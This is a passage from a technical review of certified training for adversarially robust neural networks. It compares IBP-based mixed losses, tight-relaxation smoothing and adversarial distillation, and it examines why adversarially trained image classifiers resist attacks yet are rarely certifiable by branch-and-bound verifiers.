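$$L_a^{\text{SABR}} = \overline{L}_{a\epsilon}(x_a), \qquad x_a = \text{the point of } B_{(1-a)\epsilon}(x) \text{ nearest to } x_{\text{adv}}.$$

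On the two-neuron network at $\epsilon = 1$, a good attack returns $(1,0)$, with a margin of 1.5, and IBP gives a lower bound of $-0.5$ on the margin. The CC-IBP margin is therefore $1.5 - 2a$. The table also gives the two-class cross-entropy loss, $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin.

| Mixing weight $a$ | CC-IBP margin | CC-IBP loss | MTL-IBP loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
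| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

At $a = 0$ this is plain adversarial training. At $a = 0.5$ the input still counts as correctly classified, but with a smaller margin than any real input in the ball produces, so the gradient raises the margin more strongly. At $a = 1$ the input counts as misclassified. SABR gives the same margins here. At $a = 0.5$ its ball has centre $(0.5, 0)$ and radius 0.5, each ReLU is at most 1.5, and the IBP margin is again 0.5. The MTL-IBP loss is never below the CC-IBP loss at the same $a$, because cross-entropy is convex.

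The best value of $a$ depends heavily on the budget. On CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues found the best trade-off for CC-IBP near $a = 0.01$ at a budget of 2/255 and near 0.5 at 8/255. A value as small as 0.01 can be enough because IBP's error grows very quickly with depth, so the bound loss can be far larger than the adversarial loss. Branch and bound is less effective at larger budgets, so training has to do more to make the network easy to verify.

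TAPS uses IBP for the first layers and then runs PGD through the remaining layers, inside the box of activations that IBP computes. The box includes activations that no allowed input produces, which overestimates the worst-case loss, while PGD may underestimate it, so the two errors partly cancel. TAPS builds on COLT, which runs attacks inside layer-wise relaxations. STAPS is TAPS started from SABR's small ball. IBP-R trains on the adversarial loss plus a penalty on the area between the lines that enclose each unstable ReLU, and its attacks search a larger ball than the one to be certified.

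Developers of SABR and TAPS assumed that a mixed loss works best when it is close to the true worst-case loss. De Palma and colleagues tested this by running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each score difference of 100 images, which gave a tight upper bound on the worst-case loss. The losses closest to this bound did not produce the best-performing networks. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the best-performing loss exceeded even the upper bound, so it was certainly above the true worst-case loss. The mixing weight is therefore better understood as controlling how easy the network will be to verify than as correcting an estimate of the worst-case loss.

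The attack in these losses doesn't have to be strong. For MTL-IBP, Mao and colleagues got higher certified accuracy from one attack step than from several in most settings, although a single step is too weak for adversarial training at large perturbation budgets. They found that certified training leaves fewer ReLUs that switch between on and off within the perturbation ball, so the loss has fewer kinks and a simple attack comes closer to the maximum loss.

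### The guarantee comes from verification afterwards

For $a$ below 1, the mixed loss is generally not an upper bound on the worst-case loss. In the table above, it stays at or above the true value of 0.20 only because the attack found the true worst case. Suppose instead that $\epsilon = 2$ and the attack stops at $(-0.5, 0)$, where the margin is 3.5. IBP gives a bound of $-4.5$, so the CC-IBP margin is $3.5 - 8a$. At $a = 0.25$ this is 1.5, which suggests that the network is robust, but the true worst margin is $-0.5$, so it is not.

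A low training loss doesn't prove that a network is robust, so the developer has to run a sound verifier on the finished network. In *Compression Aware Certified Training*, Xu and Singh (2025) acknowledge that SABR is unsound but use it to train networks that remain certifiable after someone deletes some of their weights or stores the weights at lower precision. This is a reasonable choice, because an unsound training loss can make a later proof harder to find but can't make it wrong.

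Certification results depend heavily on the verifier. Mao and colleagues certified the same CIFAR-10 networks, at a perturbation budget of 2/255, with two relaxations that need little compute and with MN-BAB, a branch-and-bound verifier.

| Training loss | Certified by IBP | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
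| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

IBP can certify almost no inputs on the MTL-IBP network, even though IBP bounds were part of its training loss. Branch and bound certifies more inputs on this network than on the pure IBP network. It only has to split unstable ReLUs, and the MTL-IBP network has few of them. In samples from the ball, about 1.5% of its neurons switched between on and off, compared with 1.0% for pure IBP. These shares are lower limits, since sampling can miss a switch. The proofs took about 75 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 10 hours for the training.

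Mixed losses became useful only once fast branch-and-bound verifiers existed. If IBP had been the only verifier, the older pure IBP loss would have performed much better than mixed losses.

### Why loose bounds trained better than tight ones

CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR all use IBP, the loosest of the common relaxations. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that tighter relaxations trained worse networks, even though they prove more about a fixed network. They trained the same MNIST network with several relaxations at a budget of 0.3. They measured each relaxation's tightness as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against budget for an ordinarily trained network.

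| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (intervals only at unstable ReLUs) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Wong and Kolter's linear relaxation | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Jovanović and colleagues proved that if one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, the best network the tighter one can certify is at least as good. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, so a perfect optimiser would do at least as well with hBox. Gradient descent did worse with hBox, so the problem must lie in the optimisation. They traced it to whether the training loss is continuous and how sensitive it is to small changes in the weights.

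The discontinuity comes from the lower line that CROWN draws under an unstable ReLU. In its usual form, CROWN gives this line a slope of either 0 or 1, whichever leaves less area between the two lines. A tiny change in a weight can switch the slope and make the bound jump. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, illustrate this with a single neuron,

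$$y = \text{ReLU}(x + w) + 1, \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

The ReLU's input lies between $w - 1$ and $w + 1$. If $w$ is slightly below zero, the negative side is longer, so CROWN uses slope 0 and the lower bound on $y$ is 1. If $w$ is slightly above zero, CROWN uses slope 1 and the lower bound is $w$, which is close to 0. The true minimum is 1 in both cases, and IBP gives 1 in both. The gradient on either side of $w = 0$ does not reflect the jump in CROWN's bound, so gradient descent can step across it.

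A highly sensitive loss has more local minima where training can get stuck. IBP's loss is continuous and much less sensitive, which partly explains why training with IBP succeeds even though its bounds are loose.

Balauca and colleagues tried to remove the obstacle while keeping the tight bounds. They replaced the loss at the current weights $\theta$ with its average over random changes to those weights:

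$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, \sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\theta + \eta)\big].$$

Under a mild condition on how fast the loss grows, this average is continuous and infinitely differentiable, even if the original loss has jumps. On one small network, smoothing with $\sigma = 10^{-6}$ left the bad local minimum in place, $5 \times 10^{-5}$ removed it, and $5 \times 10^{-4}$ flattened the loss so much that the useful minimum disappeared too.

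Two methods estimate the gradient of the smoothed loss, which is an average over random changes to the weights and cannot be computed exactly. PGPE compares the losses for pairs of opposite random changes to the weights. It doesn't need the bound's gradient, so it works even with bounds that have none, but some runs took more than a week on eight graphics processors. RGS averages the ordinary gradient at two randomly changed copies of the weights. It was up to 40 times faster, but it isn't guaranteed to follow the smoothed loss across a jump in the original loss.

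Smoothing reversed the ranking of IBP and CROWN at small perturbation budgets. On MNIST at 0.1, a network with about 5,000 weights trained with ordinary gradients reached a certified accuracy of 91.2% with IBP and 90.0% with CROWN. With RGS smoothing, CROWN reached 91.9% and IBP fell to 90.5%. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a network with 1.25 million weights reached 59.3% with smoothed CROWN training and 56.4% with MTL-IBP.

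Smoothing did not help enough at larger budgets. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a five-layer network trained with smoothed CROWN bounds reached 25.3%, against 29.1% for plain IBP. Balauca and colleagues suspect that a large budget makes so many ReLUs unstable that only the strong pressure from IBP keeps the network verifiable. If so, loose bounds have a benefit separate from smoothness, because they force the network into a form that is easy to analyse.

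Their results also show that the paradox does not always occur. On a five-layer CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, CROWN training without smoothing already beat IBP, 53.2% to 45.4%. They used branch and bound to certify every network, whereas Jovanović and colleagues certified each network with the relaxation used to train it.

Tight bounds have not yet replaced IBP in practice. RGS only doubles the computation needed for training, but CROWN itself is too computationally demanding for CNN-7. Most of the best published results use this seven-layer convolutional network, which has about 17 million weights on CIFAR-10.

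### Which gains survived equal tuning

Papers on certified training usually copied published results for competing methods instead of rerunning them. Mao and colleagues reran the methods on CNN-7 with the same code, the same verifier and a systematic search for good settings. They found that earlier papers had tuned the older methods too little and had reported the best of three runs. They also found that some implementations handled batch normalisation incorrectly. Its statistics changed between the attack and the ordinary loss, so the two parts of the training loss effectively came from different networks.

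The table shows how far MTL-IBP is ahead of plain IBP, in percentage points. The tuned figures come from averages over three runs.

| Dataset and budget | Certified accuracy, as published | Certified accuracy, equally tuned | Ordinary accuracy, equally tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | +0.5 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | +10.4 | +8.7 | +12.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +5.0 |
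| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | +8.2 | +7.6 | +9.6 |

The large gains at small budgets on colour photographs remained, but the gains in certified accuracy on MNIST and at 8/255 mostly disappeared. At 8/255, the remaining gain of 0.2 points is within the variation between runs. Mixing in an attack instead helps the network classify more unaltered images correctly at the same certified accuracy.

Differences among the mixed losses are smaller still. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP all averaged between 63.6% and 64.0% certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, MTL-IBP reached 27.5% and SABR 21.1%. Tuning probably explains this gap too, because Mao and colleagues mostly kept SABR's box size from earlier papers. In four runs of each method on the same benchmark, De Palma got 26.5% for SABR and 26.4% for MTL-IBP. This supports the view that the freedom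 to choose $a$ matters more than the particular formula.

At a perturbation size of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, every ReLU network in these comparisons reaches about 35% certified accuracy. SortNet, an architecture that limits how fast its outputs can change, reaches 40.4%. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this perturbation size, in which case better losses alone would not close the gap.

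### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Adversarially trained networks classify more images correctly than certified ones and resist attacks better, but verifiers can certify very few of their answers. In February 2026, De Palma used them as teachers in distillation, which trains one network (the student) to match the outputs or internal activations of another (the teacher). The method, CC-Dist, adds a distillation term to the CC-IBP loss.

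Teacher and student are both CNN-7 networks. The developer first trains the teacher against a 10-step PGD attack and then freezes it. The distillation term compares the two networks' features, the activations that enter the last layer. For each feature of the student, IBP gives a lower and an upper limit over the ball. CC-Dist moves both limits towards the feature's value at the attacked input, using the same mixing weight $a$ as the CC-IBP loss. It then takes the squared distance from the teacher's value on the unaltered image to the further of the two limits:

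$$R_a(x) = \sum_i \max\big\{(\underline{h}_{a,i} - t_i)^2,\; (\overline{h}_{a,i} - t_i)^2\big\}.$$

Here $t_i$ is the teacher's feature, and $\underline{h}_{a,i}$ and $\overline{h}_{a,i}$ are the student's adjusted limits. For example, if a feature equals 1 at the attacked input and has IBP limits of 0 and 3, then with $a = 0.5$ the adjusted limits are 0.5 and 2. If the teacher's value is 1.2, the upper limit is further away, at 0.8, so the feature adds $0.8^2 = 0.64$ to the sum. The full loss is $L_a^{\text{CC}} + \beta R_a$, with $\beta$ set to 5 divided by the number of features.

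De Palma trained each network six times and certified it by branch and bound, with up to 600 seconds per image. The table gives means and 95% confidence intervals. ImageNet64 is a version of the ImageNet photograph collection with each image reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

| Dataset and budget | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.59 ± 0.15% | 70.62 ± 0.17% | 64.43 ± 0.24% |
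| | CC-IBP | 79.83 ± 0.29% | 69.03 ± 0.31% | 63.51 ± 0.25% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.18 ± 0.25% | 36.40 ± 0.35% | 35.05 ± 0.50% |
| | CC-IBP | 54.13 ± 0.32% | 36.06 ± 0.42% | 34.89 ± 0.39% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.86 ± 0.21% | 32.30 ± 0.07% | 27.61 ± 0.21% |
| | CC-IBP | 41.31 ± 0.40% | 30.00 ± 0.25% | 26.45 ± 0.24% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.62 ± 0.94% | 18.35 ± 0.69% | 14.12 ± 0.19% |
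| | CC-IBP | 26.41 ± 0.95% | 16.75 ± 0.52% | 13.56 ± 0.15% |

Distillation improved all three measures at the small budgets, raising certified accuracy by 0.6 to 1.2 points. At 8/255, only ordinary accuracy clearly improved. The teacher's robustness mattered, since teachers trained on unaltered images produced worse students. An adversarially trained network evidently learns features that are useful to a certifiable network, even though its own answers are hard to certify.

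In June 2026, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, proposed a simpler use of the teacher. Their method, AD-CERT, leaves the features alone and compares output probabilities:

$$L = (1-a)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + a\,\overline{L}(x).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The student has to give the attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered one, so the target is finite. If the teacher assigns 90% to one class and 10% to another, the student's ideal score difference is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, whereas ordinary adversarial training always rewards a larger margin. The first term is no longer a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so AD-CERT is not expressive in the formal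 sense. If AD-CERT works as well as CC-Dist, that weakens the case for strictly requiring expressivity.

Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT and CC-Dist using the same teacher, code and settings. AD-CERT had the higher certified accuracy, with 65.2% against 59.8% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 27.7% against 23.6% on TinyImageNet. But the settings were chosen for AD-CERT, and CC-Dist did much worse here than in De Palma's six runs. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap, though they saw a similar pattern with other teachers.

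On each method's own best published results, AD-CERT leads by only 0.3 to 0.5 points in certified accuracy, while CC-Dist leads by 1.4 to 3.7 points in ordinary accuracy. Given the results on MNIST and at 8/255, such a small lead in certified accuracy is weak evidence that one method is better. The two look more like different points on the same trade-off between certified and ordinary accuracy.

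### Training controllers on whole sets

Bound-based training also works outside image classification. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues) applies it to reinforcement learning controllers that output continuous commands, such as how hard to steer. These controllers have no classes and therefore no margin, so the method propagates the whole set of perturbed inputs through the network and penalises the size of the resulting output set. Each output in the set has its own gradient, which lets training balance accuracy against robustness. The method uses no attack, so it is closer to the pure bound losses of 2018 than to CC-IBP or AD-CERT.

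The resulting controllers could be verified for perturbations up to 9 times larger than was possible for controllers trained by standard reinforcement learning. That baseline had no robustness training, so the factor of 9 doesn't measure an advantage over adversarial training. The 2024 version of the paper compares the method with adversarial training and reports that controllers trained on adversarial inputs improved only against the attack used in training. On image classifiers, adversarial training can improve robustness to other attacks too, as the distances proven by Carlini and colleagues show.

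## Robust networks that verifiers cannot certify

A network can withstand strong attacks on most test images while a verifier proves it robust on almost none of them. De Palma measured this gap by running branch and bound on the adversarially trained teachers and on the CC-Dist students distilled from them.

| Dataset and budget | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy (first 500 images) |
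|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| | Student | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| | Student | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| | Student | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | Teacher | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% |
| | Student | 28.17% | 17.87% | 5.6% |

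The verifier had at most 600 seconds per image. It is so slow on the teachers that De Palma certified only the first 500 test images, whereas the AutoAttack figures cover the whole test set, so the last two columns are not strictly comparable. The difference hardly matters on CIFAR-10, where the students' certified accuracy on the whole test set is 64.60% and 35.52%. It does matter on TinyImageNet, where the student's certified accuracy is 32.6% on the first 500 images but 27.88% on the whole set. The 32.6% is higher than the student's accuracy under AutoAttack, which would be impossible if both were measured on the same images.

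Mao and colleagues found the same gap using different code and a different verifier. Their PGD-trained CNN-7 classified 72.41% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack at 2/255, but the verifier certified none of the first ten images in 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are weak evidence on their own, because a verifier that could certify a quarter of all images would still fail on ten in a row about once in 18 tries. Chance is a much less likely explanation for De Palma's six successes in 500.

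### Missed counterexamples, loose bounds or too little time

Such a gap has three possible causes. The network may be less robust than it looks because the attacks missed some counterexamples. The verifier's bounds may be too loose to prove a property that holds. Or the verifier may run out of time before it finds a proof.

When an attack finds no adversarial example for an image and a relaxation fails to certify it, an exact solver can determine which method fell short, if it finishes. A counterexample means the attack missed something, while a proof means the relaxation was too loose. A relaxation alone can't settle this because, as Maleki and Adibi point out, its failure to certify an input doesn't show whether that input is robust.

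Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, ran all the necessary methods on the same small networks. One was an adversarially trained MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. At a budget of 0.1, with an hour per image for the mixed-integer solver, its test images divided as follows:

| Outcome | Share of test images |
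|---|---|
| Misclassified, or PGD finds a counterexample | 15.86% |
| Only the exact solver finds a counterexample | 0.39% |
| The exact solver runs out of time | 18.12% |
| The exact solver proves robustness | 65.63% |

The best possible relaxation that treats each neuron separately proved robustness for only 38.41% of the images, and Wong and Kolter's faster version for 28.66%. So at least 27% of the images were robust but could not be proved robust by any relaxation of this kind. Missed counterexamples could account for at most 18.5%, and only if there was one for every image on which the solver timed out. Loose bounds were therefore the largest cause. For a separate network of the same design, trained and tested at a budget of 0.03, only 1.6% of images were unresolved, and the solver found a counterexample that PGD had missed on only 0.01%.

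Attacks sometimes miss counterexamples. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) describes an MNIST image of an 8 for which PGD found no counterexample at a budget of 0.1, despite 200 steps and 10 random restarts. An exact solver found an image within that budget that the network labelled a 2. From much of the space within the budget, the gradient led PGD towards a different region. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports that PGD misses counterexamples on a larger share of images as the budget grows.

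Missed counterexamples seem unlikely to explain the gap for De Palma's teacher at 2/255. On the student, AutoAttack can have missed counterexamples on at most 6.1% of test images, the difference between 70.71% and 64.60%. To explain the teacher's gap, it would have to miss them on about 72%. The teacher may be harder to attack than the student, but on Carlini and colleagues' small networks, adversarial training made no such difference to how close the attack came to the optimum.

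That leaves loose bounds and computing time, which are hard to separate for branch and bound. The method is complete, so it can still reach an answer from loose bounds, but it has to split more cases and can run out of time first. De Palma saw this trade-off between tightness and speed on the TinyImageNet and ImageNet64 teachers, where the verifier was more effective when it started from looser bounds that were faster to compute.

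The clearest evidence that computing time matters comes from Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. Their exact verifier, given an hour per image, proved robustness for 19% of images on an adversarially trained MNIST network. They then trained the network with an $\ell_1$ penalty, which pushes weights towards zero, and deleted the smallest weights. The verifier now succeeded on 89% of images with a two-minute limit, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 99.17% to 98.99%. This shows that a low certified accuracy can reflect weights that are hard to verify more than any weakness to attack, although it doesn't prove that the original network was equally robust, because its weights were different.

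The same penalty may explain why the TinyImageNet teacher did so much better than the others. De Palma trained it with an $\ell_1$ penalty ten times as strong as the one used for the ImageNet64 teacher, which had the same budget but no certified images. The datasets also differ, so this is only a plausible guess.

### What makes a network hard to verify

The main obstacle to verification is the number of unstable ReLUs, because each one can double the number of cases that branch and bound has to examine. Xiao and colleagues therefore expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs, all unstable.

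They tested the effect of instability directly by adding a penalty to the training loss for each ReLU, with $l$ and $u$ as the limits on its input:

$$-\tanh(1 + l\,u).$$

If the limits have the same sign, their product is positive and the penalty is close to its minimum of $-1$. If zero lies well inside the interval, the product is strongly negative and the penalty approaches $+1$. Training therefore moves the limits to the same side of zero. On MNIST with perturbations of up to 0.1, one setting reduced the number of unstable ReLUs by 84% and made verification 65 times faster, but lowered ordinary accuracy by one percentage point.

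Adversarial training also reduces instability, but not by enough. In Mao and colleagues' MNIST samples, adversarially trained networks had far fewer switching neurons than ordinary ones. But at a perturbation budget of 0.1, a network trained with EDAC, a strong form of adversarial training, still had about three times as many as an IBP-trained network.

Bounds get looser with depth because their errors compound. Suppose one layer turns $(a, b)$ into $(a+b,\; a-b)$, and the next takes half the sum and half the difference of those values, which gives back $(a, b)$. Suppose also that large constants keep every ReLU on. If $a$ and $b$ start in $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$, they are still in that range after both layers. IBP gives $[-2\epsilon, 2\epsilon]$ because it treats $a+b$ and $a-b$ as independent. Each further pair of layers doubles the width, so after ten layers the interval is 32 times too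 wide.

CROWN would be exact in this example because no ReLU is unstable, but when some are, it too loses precision. For a ReLU whose input lies between $-r$ and $r$, the upper line is $r/2$ too high at zero, so wider limits at one layer produce looser lines at the next. Wide limits also make stable neurons look unstable, so the verifier splits them unnecessarily. Xiao and colleagues found that simple interval arithmetic overestimated the number of unstable ReLUs in the third layer of their MNIST networks by 128.5%. A version that cancelled repeated terms reduced the overestimate to less than 36.8%.

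Better lines can tighten the bounds only up to a limit, which Salman and colleagues call the convex relaxation barrier. They studied the optimal relaxation, in which a verifier uses the tightest convex region around each ReLU separately. For an unstable ReLU, this region is a triangle bounded below by the ReLU's own graph and above by CROWN's upper line. They proved that CROWN, Wong and Kolter's method and several others, including some that work with the dual problem, can never give a better bound than this relaxation.

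For the two-neuron network, the best bound that any choice of lines can give is $3.5 - 3\epsilon$. This is negative at $\epsilon = 1.5$, so no choice of lines can prove the network robust there.

Reaching the barrier on larger networks requires solving two linear programs for every neuron, one for each limit. The experiments used more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines, and the improvement was small. For ten MNIST images, the smallest damaging perturbation that PGD found was typically 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest perturbation the relaxation could certify, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. On networks trained with Wong and Kolter's loss, the ratio was below 1.5. The barrier is therefore a serious problem mainly for networks whose training did not account for it.

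A relaxation can also treat several neurons together. On the two-neuron network, adding the constraint that the two ReLUs sum to at most $2\epsilon$ would make the bound exact. But Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) showed in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that these relaxations have their own barrier, which they describe as universal for convex methods. Branch and bound overcomes these barriers by splitting the problem, which increases the running time.

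Network size affects certification for the same reasons. Xiao and colleagues compared a small and a large MNIST network, both trained with their penalty at a budget of 0.3. The large network had higher accuracy under PGD (93.25% against 92.05%) but lower certified accuracy (59.60% against 80.68%). The comparison isn't perfect, because they verified only 1,000 images on the large network and had to use the simpler interval arithmetic when training it.

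### Variation between training runs

Two networks with the same design, data and accuracy can differ greatly in how much a verifier can prove about them. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices. They stopped training each network once it reached 99.4% accuracy, then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, allowing five minutes per image.

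At a budget of 0.007, the verifier certified 54.3% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across networks. The standard deviation in ordinary accuracy was 0.057 points. On a second dataset, used to train networks to identify frost in photographs of Mars, the standard deviation in certified robustness ranged from 4.9 to 11.8 points, depending on the budget.

Le and Cao compared these figures with the gains reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which gave confidence intervals. The largest gain was 9.85 points, so they concluded that many such results are unconvincing. That conclusion is too strong, because their networks were trained in the ordinary way, whereas the papers concern methods meant to make networks certifiable. Across De Palma's six CC-Dist runs at 2/255, the 95% confidence interval extended only 0.24 points either side of the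 mean.

The choice of budget also makes the variation look larger than it is. Average certification on MNIST fell from 81.6% at a budget of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.001 in the budget that a network can tolerate. Near the middle of such a steep curve, this modest difference changes whether many images are certified.

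Even so, the differences on MNIST were real properties of the networks. When Le and Cao divided the 100 images in half, the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.966. On the Mars images the correlation fell as low as 0.311, so picking the best seed on one test set might not help on another. The study counted only proofs, so it doesn't show whether the worse networks were less robust or just harder to verify. It also doesn't show how much adversarially trained networks vary, which matters here because each of De Palma's teacher results comes from a single network.

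### The Veriphi results

*Veriphi*, a June 2026 preprint by Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, seems to contradict all this. They report that a verifier certified up to 94% of CIFAR-10 images on a PGD-trained network, and that IBP training was almost useless on this dataset. They conclude that developers should prefer adversarial training for complex images.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
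|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82% | 55% | 13% | 1% | 0% |
| IBP, trained at 2/255 | 78% | 51% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| PGD, trained at 8/255 | 94% | 90% | 80% | 67% | 58% |

The budget explains part of the contrast with De Palma. The 94% is for a budget of 0.001, about a quarter of 1/255. At the largest budget, 0.008 (close to 2/255), the figure is 58%, still far above the teacher's 1.2%.

The network's size and training probably explain much of what remains. It has roughly 191,000 parameters, compared with about 17 million for CNN-7, and Deshmukh and colleagues trained it against perturbations four times as large as the largest they tested. Xiao and colleagues had already certified 45.53% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 on a small network using adversarial training, an $\ell_1$ penalty and pruning, so a high certified rate for a small PGD-trained network is believable. The sample of 512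 random images gives a margin of error of about four percentage points at 58%, which is too small to be the explanation.

But the 94% is almost certainly not certified accuracy in the usual sense. Under the preprint's definition, the verifier has to prove that the true class has the highest score, so the network would have to classify at least 94% of the images correctly. CNN-7 reaches only 91.3% with ordinary training and 78.7% with PGD training at 8/255, and a much smaller, fully connected network is very unlikely to do better. Deshmukh and colleagues do not report ordinary accuracy, and their percentages may cover only images that the network classified correctly. In that case, if the network's accuracy were 50.7%, like that of the small network that Xiao and colleagues trained at 8/255, the 58% would mean a certified accuracy of about 29%.

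The MNIST results have a more basic problem. For the IBP-trained network, the certified share rises from 18% at a budget of 0.01 to 77% at 0.06. A proof at 0.06 also covers every perturbation up to 0.01, so the share at 0.01 should be at least as high. Variation between random samples of 512 images can't explain a difference this large. Either the figures come from different networks or something went wrong in the verification.

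Deshmukh and colleagues are also wrong to suggest that the number of pixels defeats IBP, because Mao and colleagues certified 55.99% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 on an IBP-trained network. The IBP network in *Veriphi* did no better than the ordinary one at any perturbation budget, which suggests that its training failed. *Veriphi* is therefore weak evidence against the gap that De Palma found on CNN-7.

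### The accuracy that certifiable networks lose

Making a network certifiable usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. The table compares CNN-7 networks. The figures for ordinary training and for MNIST come from Mao and colleagues, who used MTL-IBP to train the certifiable networks. The other figures are for De Palma's teacher and student networks.

| Dataset and budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Certifiable network |
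|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50% | 99.47% | 99.18% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50% | 99.43% | 98.74% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 88.23% | 81.55% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 78.16% | 55.13% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 47.18% | 43.78% |

On MNIST, the certifiable network gives up almost no ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it misclassifies 45% of unaltered images, 23 points more than the adversarially trained network. In exchange, it can be proved robust on about 35% of images. The adversarially trained network might be robust on up to 41.62%, but the verifier couldn't confirm robustness on any of the 500 images it tried.

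Part of the reason is that training for tight bounds restricts what the network can compute. A ReLU that stays off throughout the ball doesn't widen the bounds, but it doesn't help classify the image either. Mao and colleagues found that IBP training turns many neurons off. They also found that at the larger CIFAR-10 budget, even the newer certified training methods left too few neurons active, whereas adversarial training did not.

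A network can become easier to verify but less resistant to attacks. On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, Xiao and colleagues' stability penalty raised the share of images they could prove robust from 7.09% to 20.27%. But it lowered accuracy under PGD attack from 31.28% to 26.78%, and ordinary accuracy from 50.69% to 40.45%.

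## Whether the difference is one of degree or of kind

De Palma's adversarially trained teacher withstood AutoAttack on 73% of CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation budget of 2/255, but branch and bound certified only about 1% of the images it was run on. This gap can be read as a difference of degree, if proof is a very strict form of testing, or as a difference of kind, if attacks and verifiers produce different things and no amount of testing constitutes a proof.

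Which reading is right depends on what one compares. There are at least four candidates:

- the losses that developers minimise in training;
- the procedures that search for a counterexample or a proof;
- the evidence that exists when the search ends;
- the claim that this evidence supports.

The losses differ only in degree, and the search procedures mostly do too. The evidence and the claims it can support differ in kind, but that difference depends on the result, not on whether an attack or a verifier produced it. A counterexample or a proof settles whether the network is robust, while a failed attack or an answer of "unknown" leaves the question open.

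### The argument for a difference of degree

The argument has three premises:

1. Attacks and verifiers approximate the same quantity, the worst-case loss.
2. Training losses run continuously from one method to the other.
3. Testing every member of a finite set of inputs is a proof about that set.

If all three hold, a proof looks like what testing becomes when someone pushes it far enough.

*A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) gives the most systematic statement of the first premise. It treats the search for adversarial examples as a formal verification problem in which the network is the system, the attacker is its environment and robustness is the specification. An adversarial example must be an admissible input, lie within a chosen distance of the original, and change the network's behaviour by at least a stated amount. An attack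 looks for such an input, and a verifier tries to show that none exists.

Two methods can address the same question and still give different kinds of answers. Dreossi and colleagues call verification "orthogonal" to finding adversarial examples, since an attack needs to find only one input, while verification has to cover all of them. An exact solver does both jobs, because it returns the worst input along with a proof that no other input is worse. But exact solvers often fail to finish on networks of useful size, so in practice people have to interpret approximate results, which differ in kind between the two methods.

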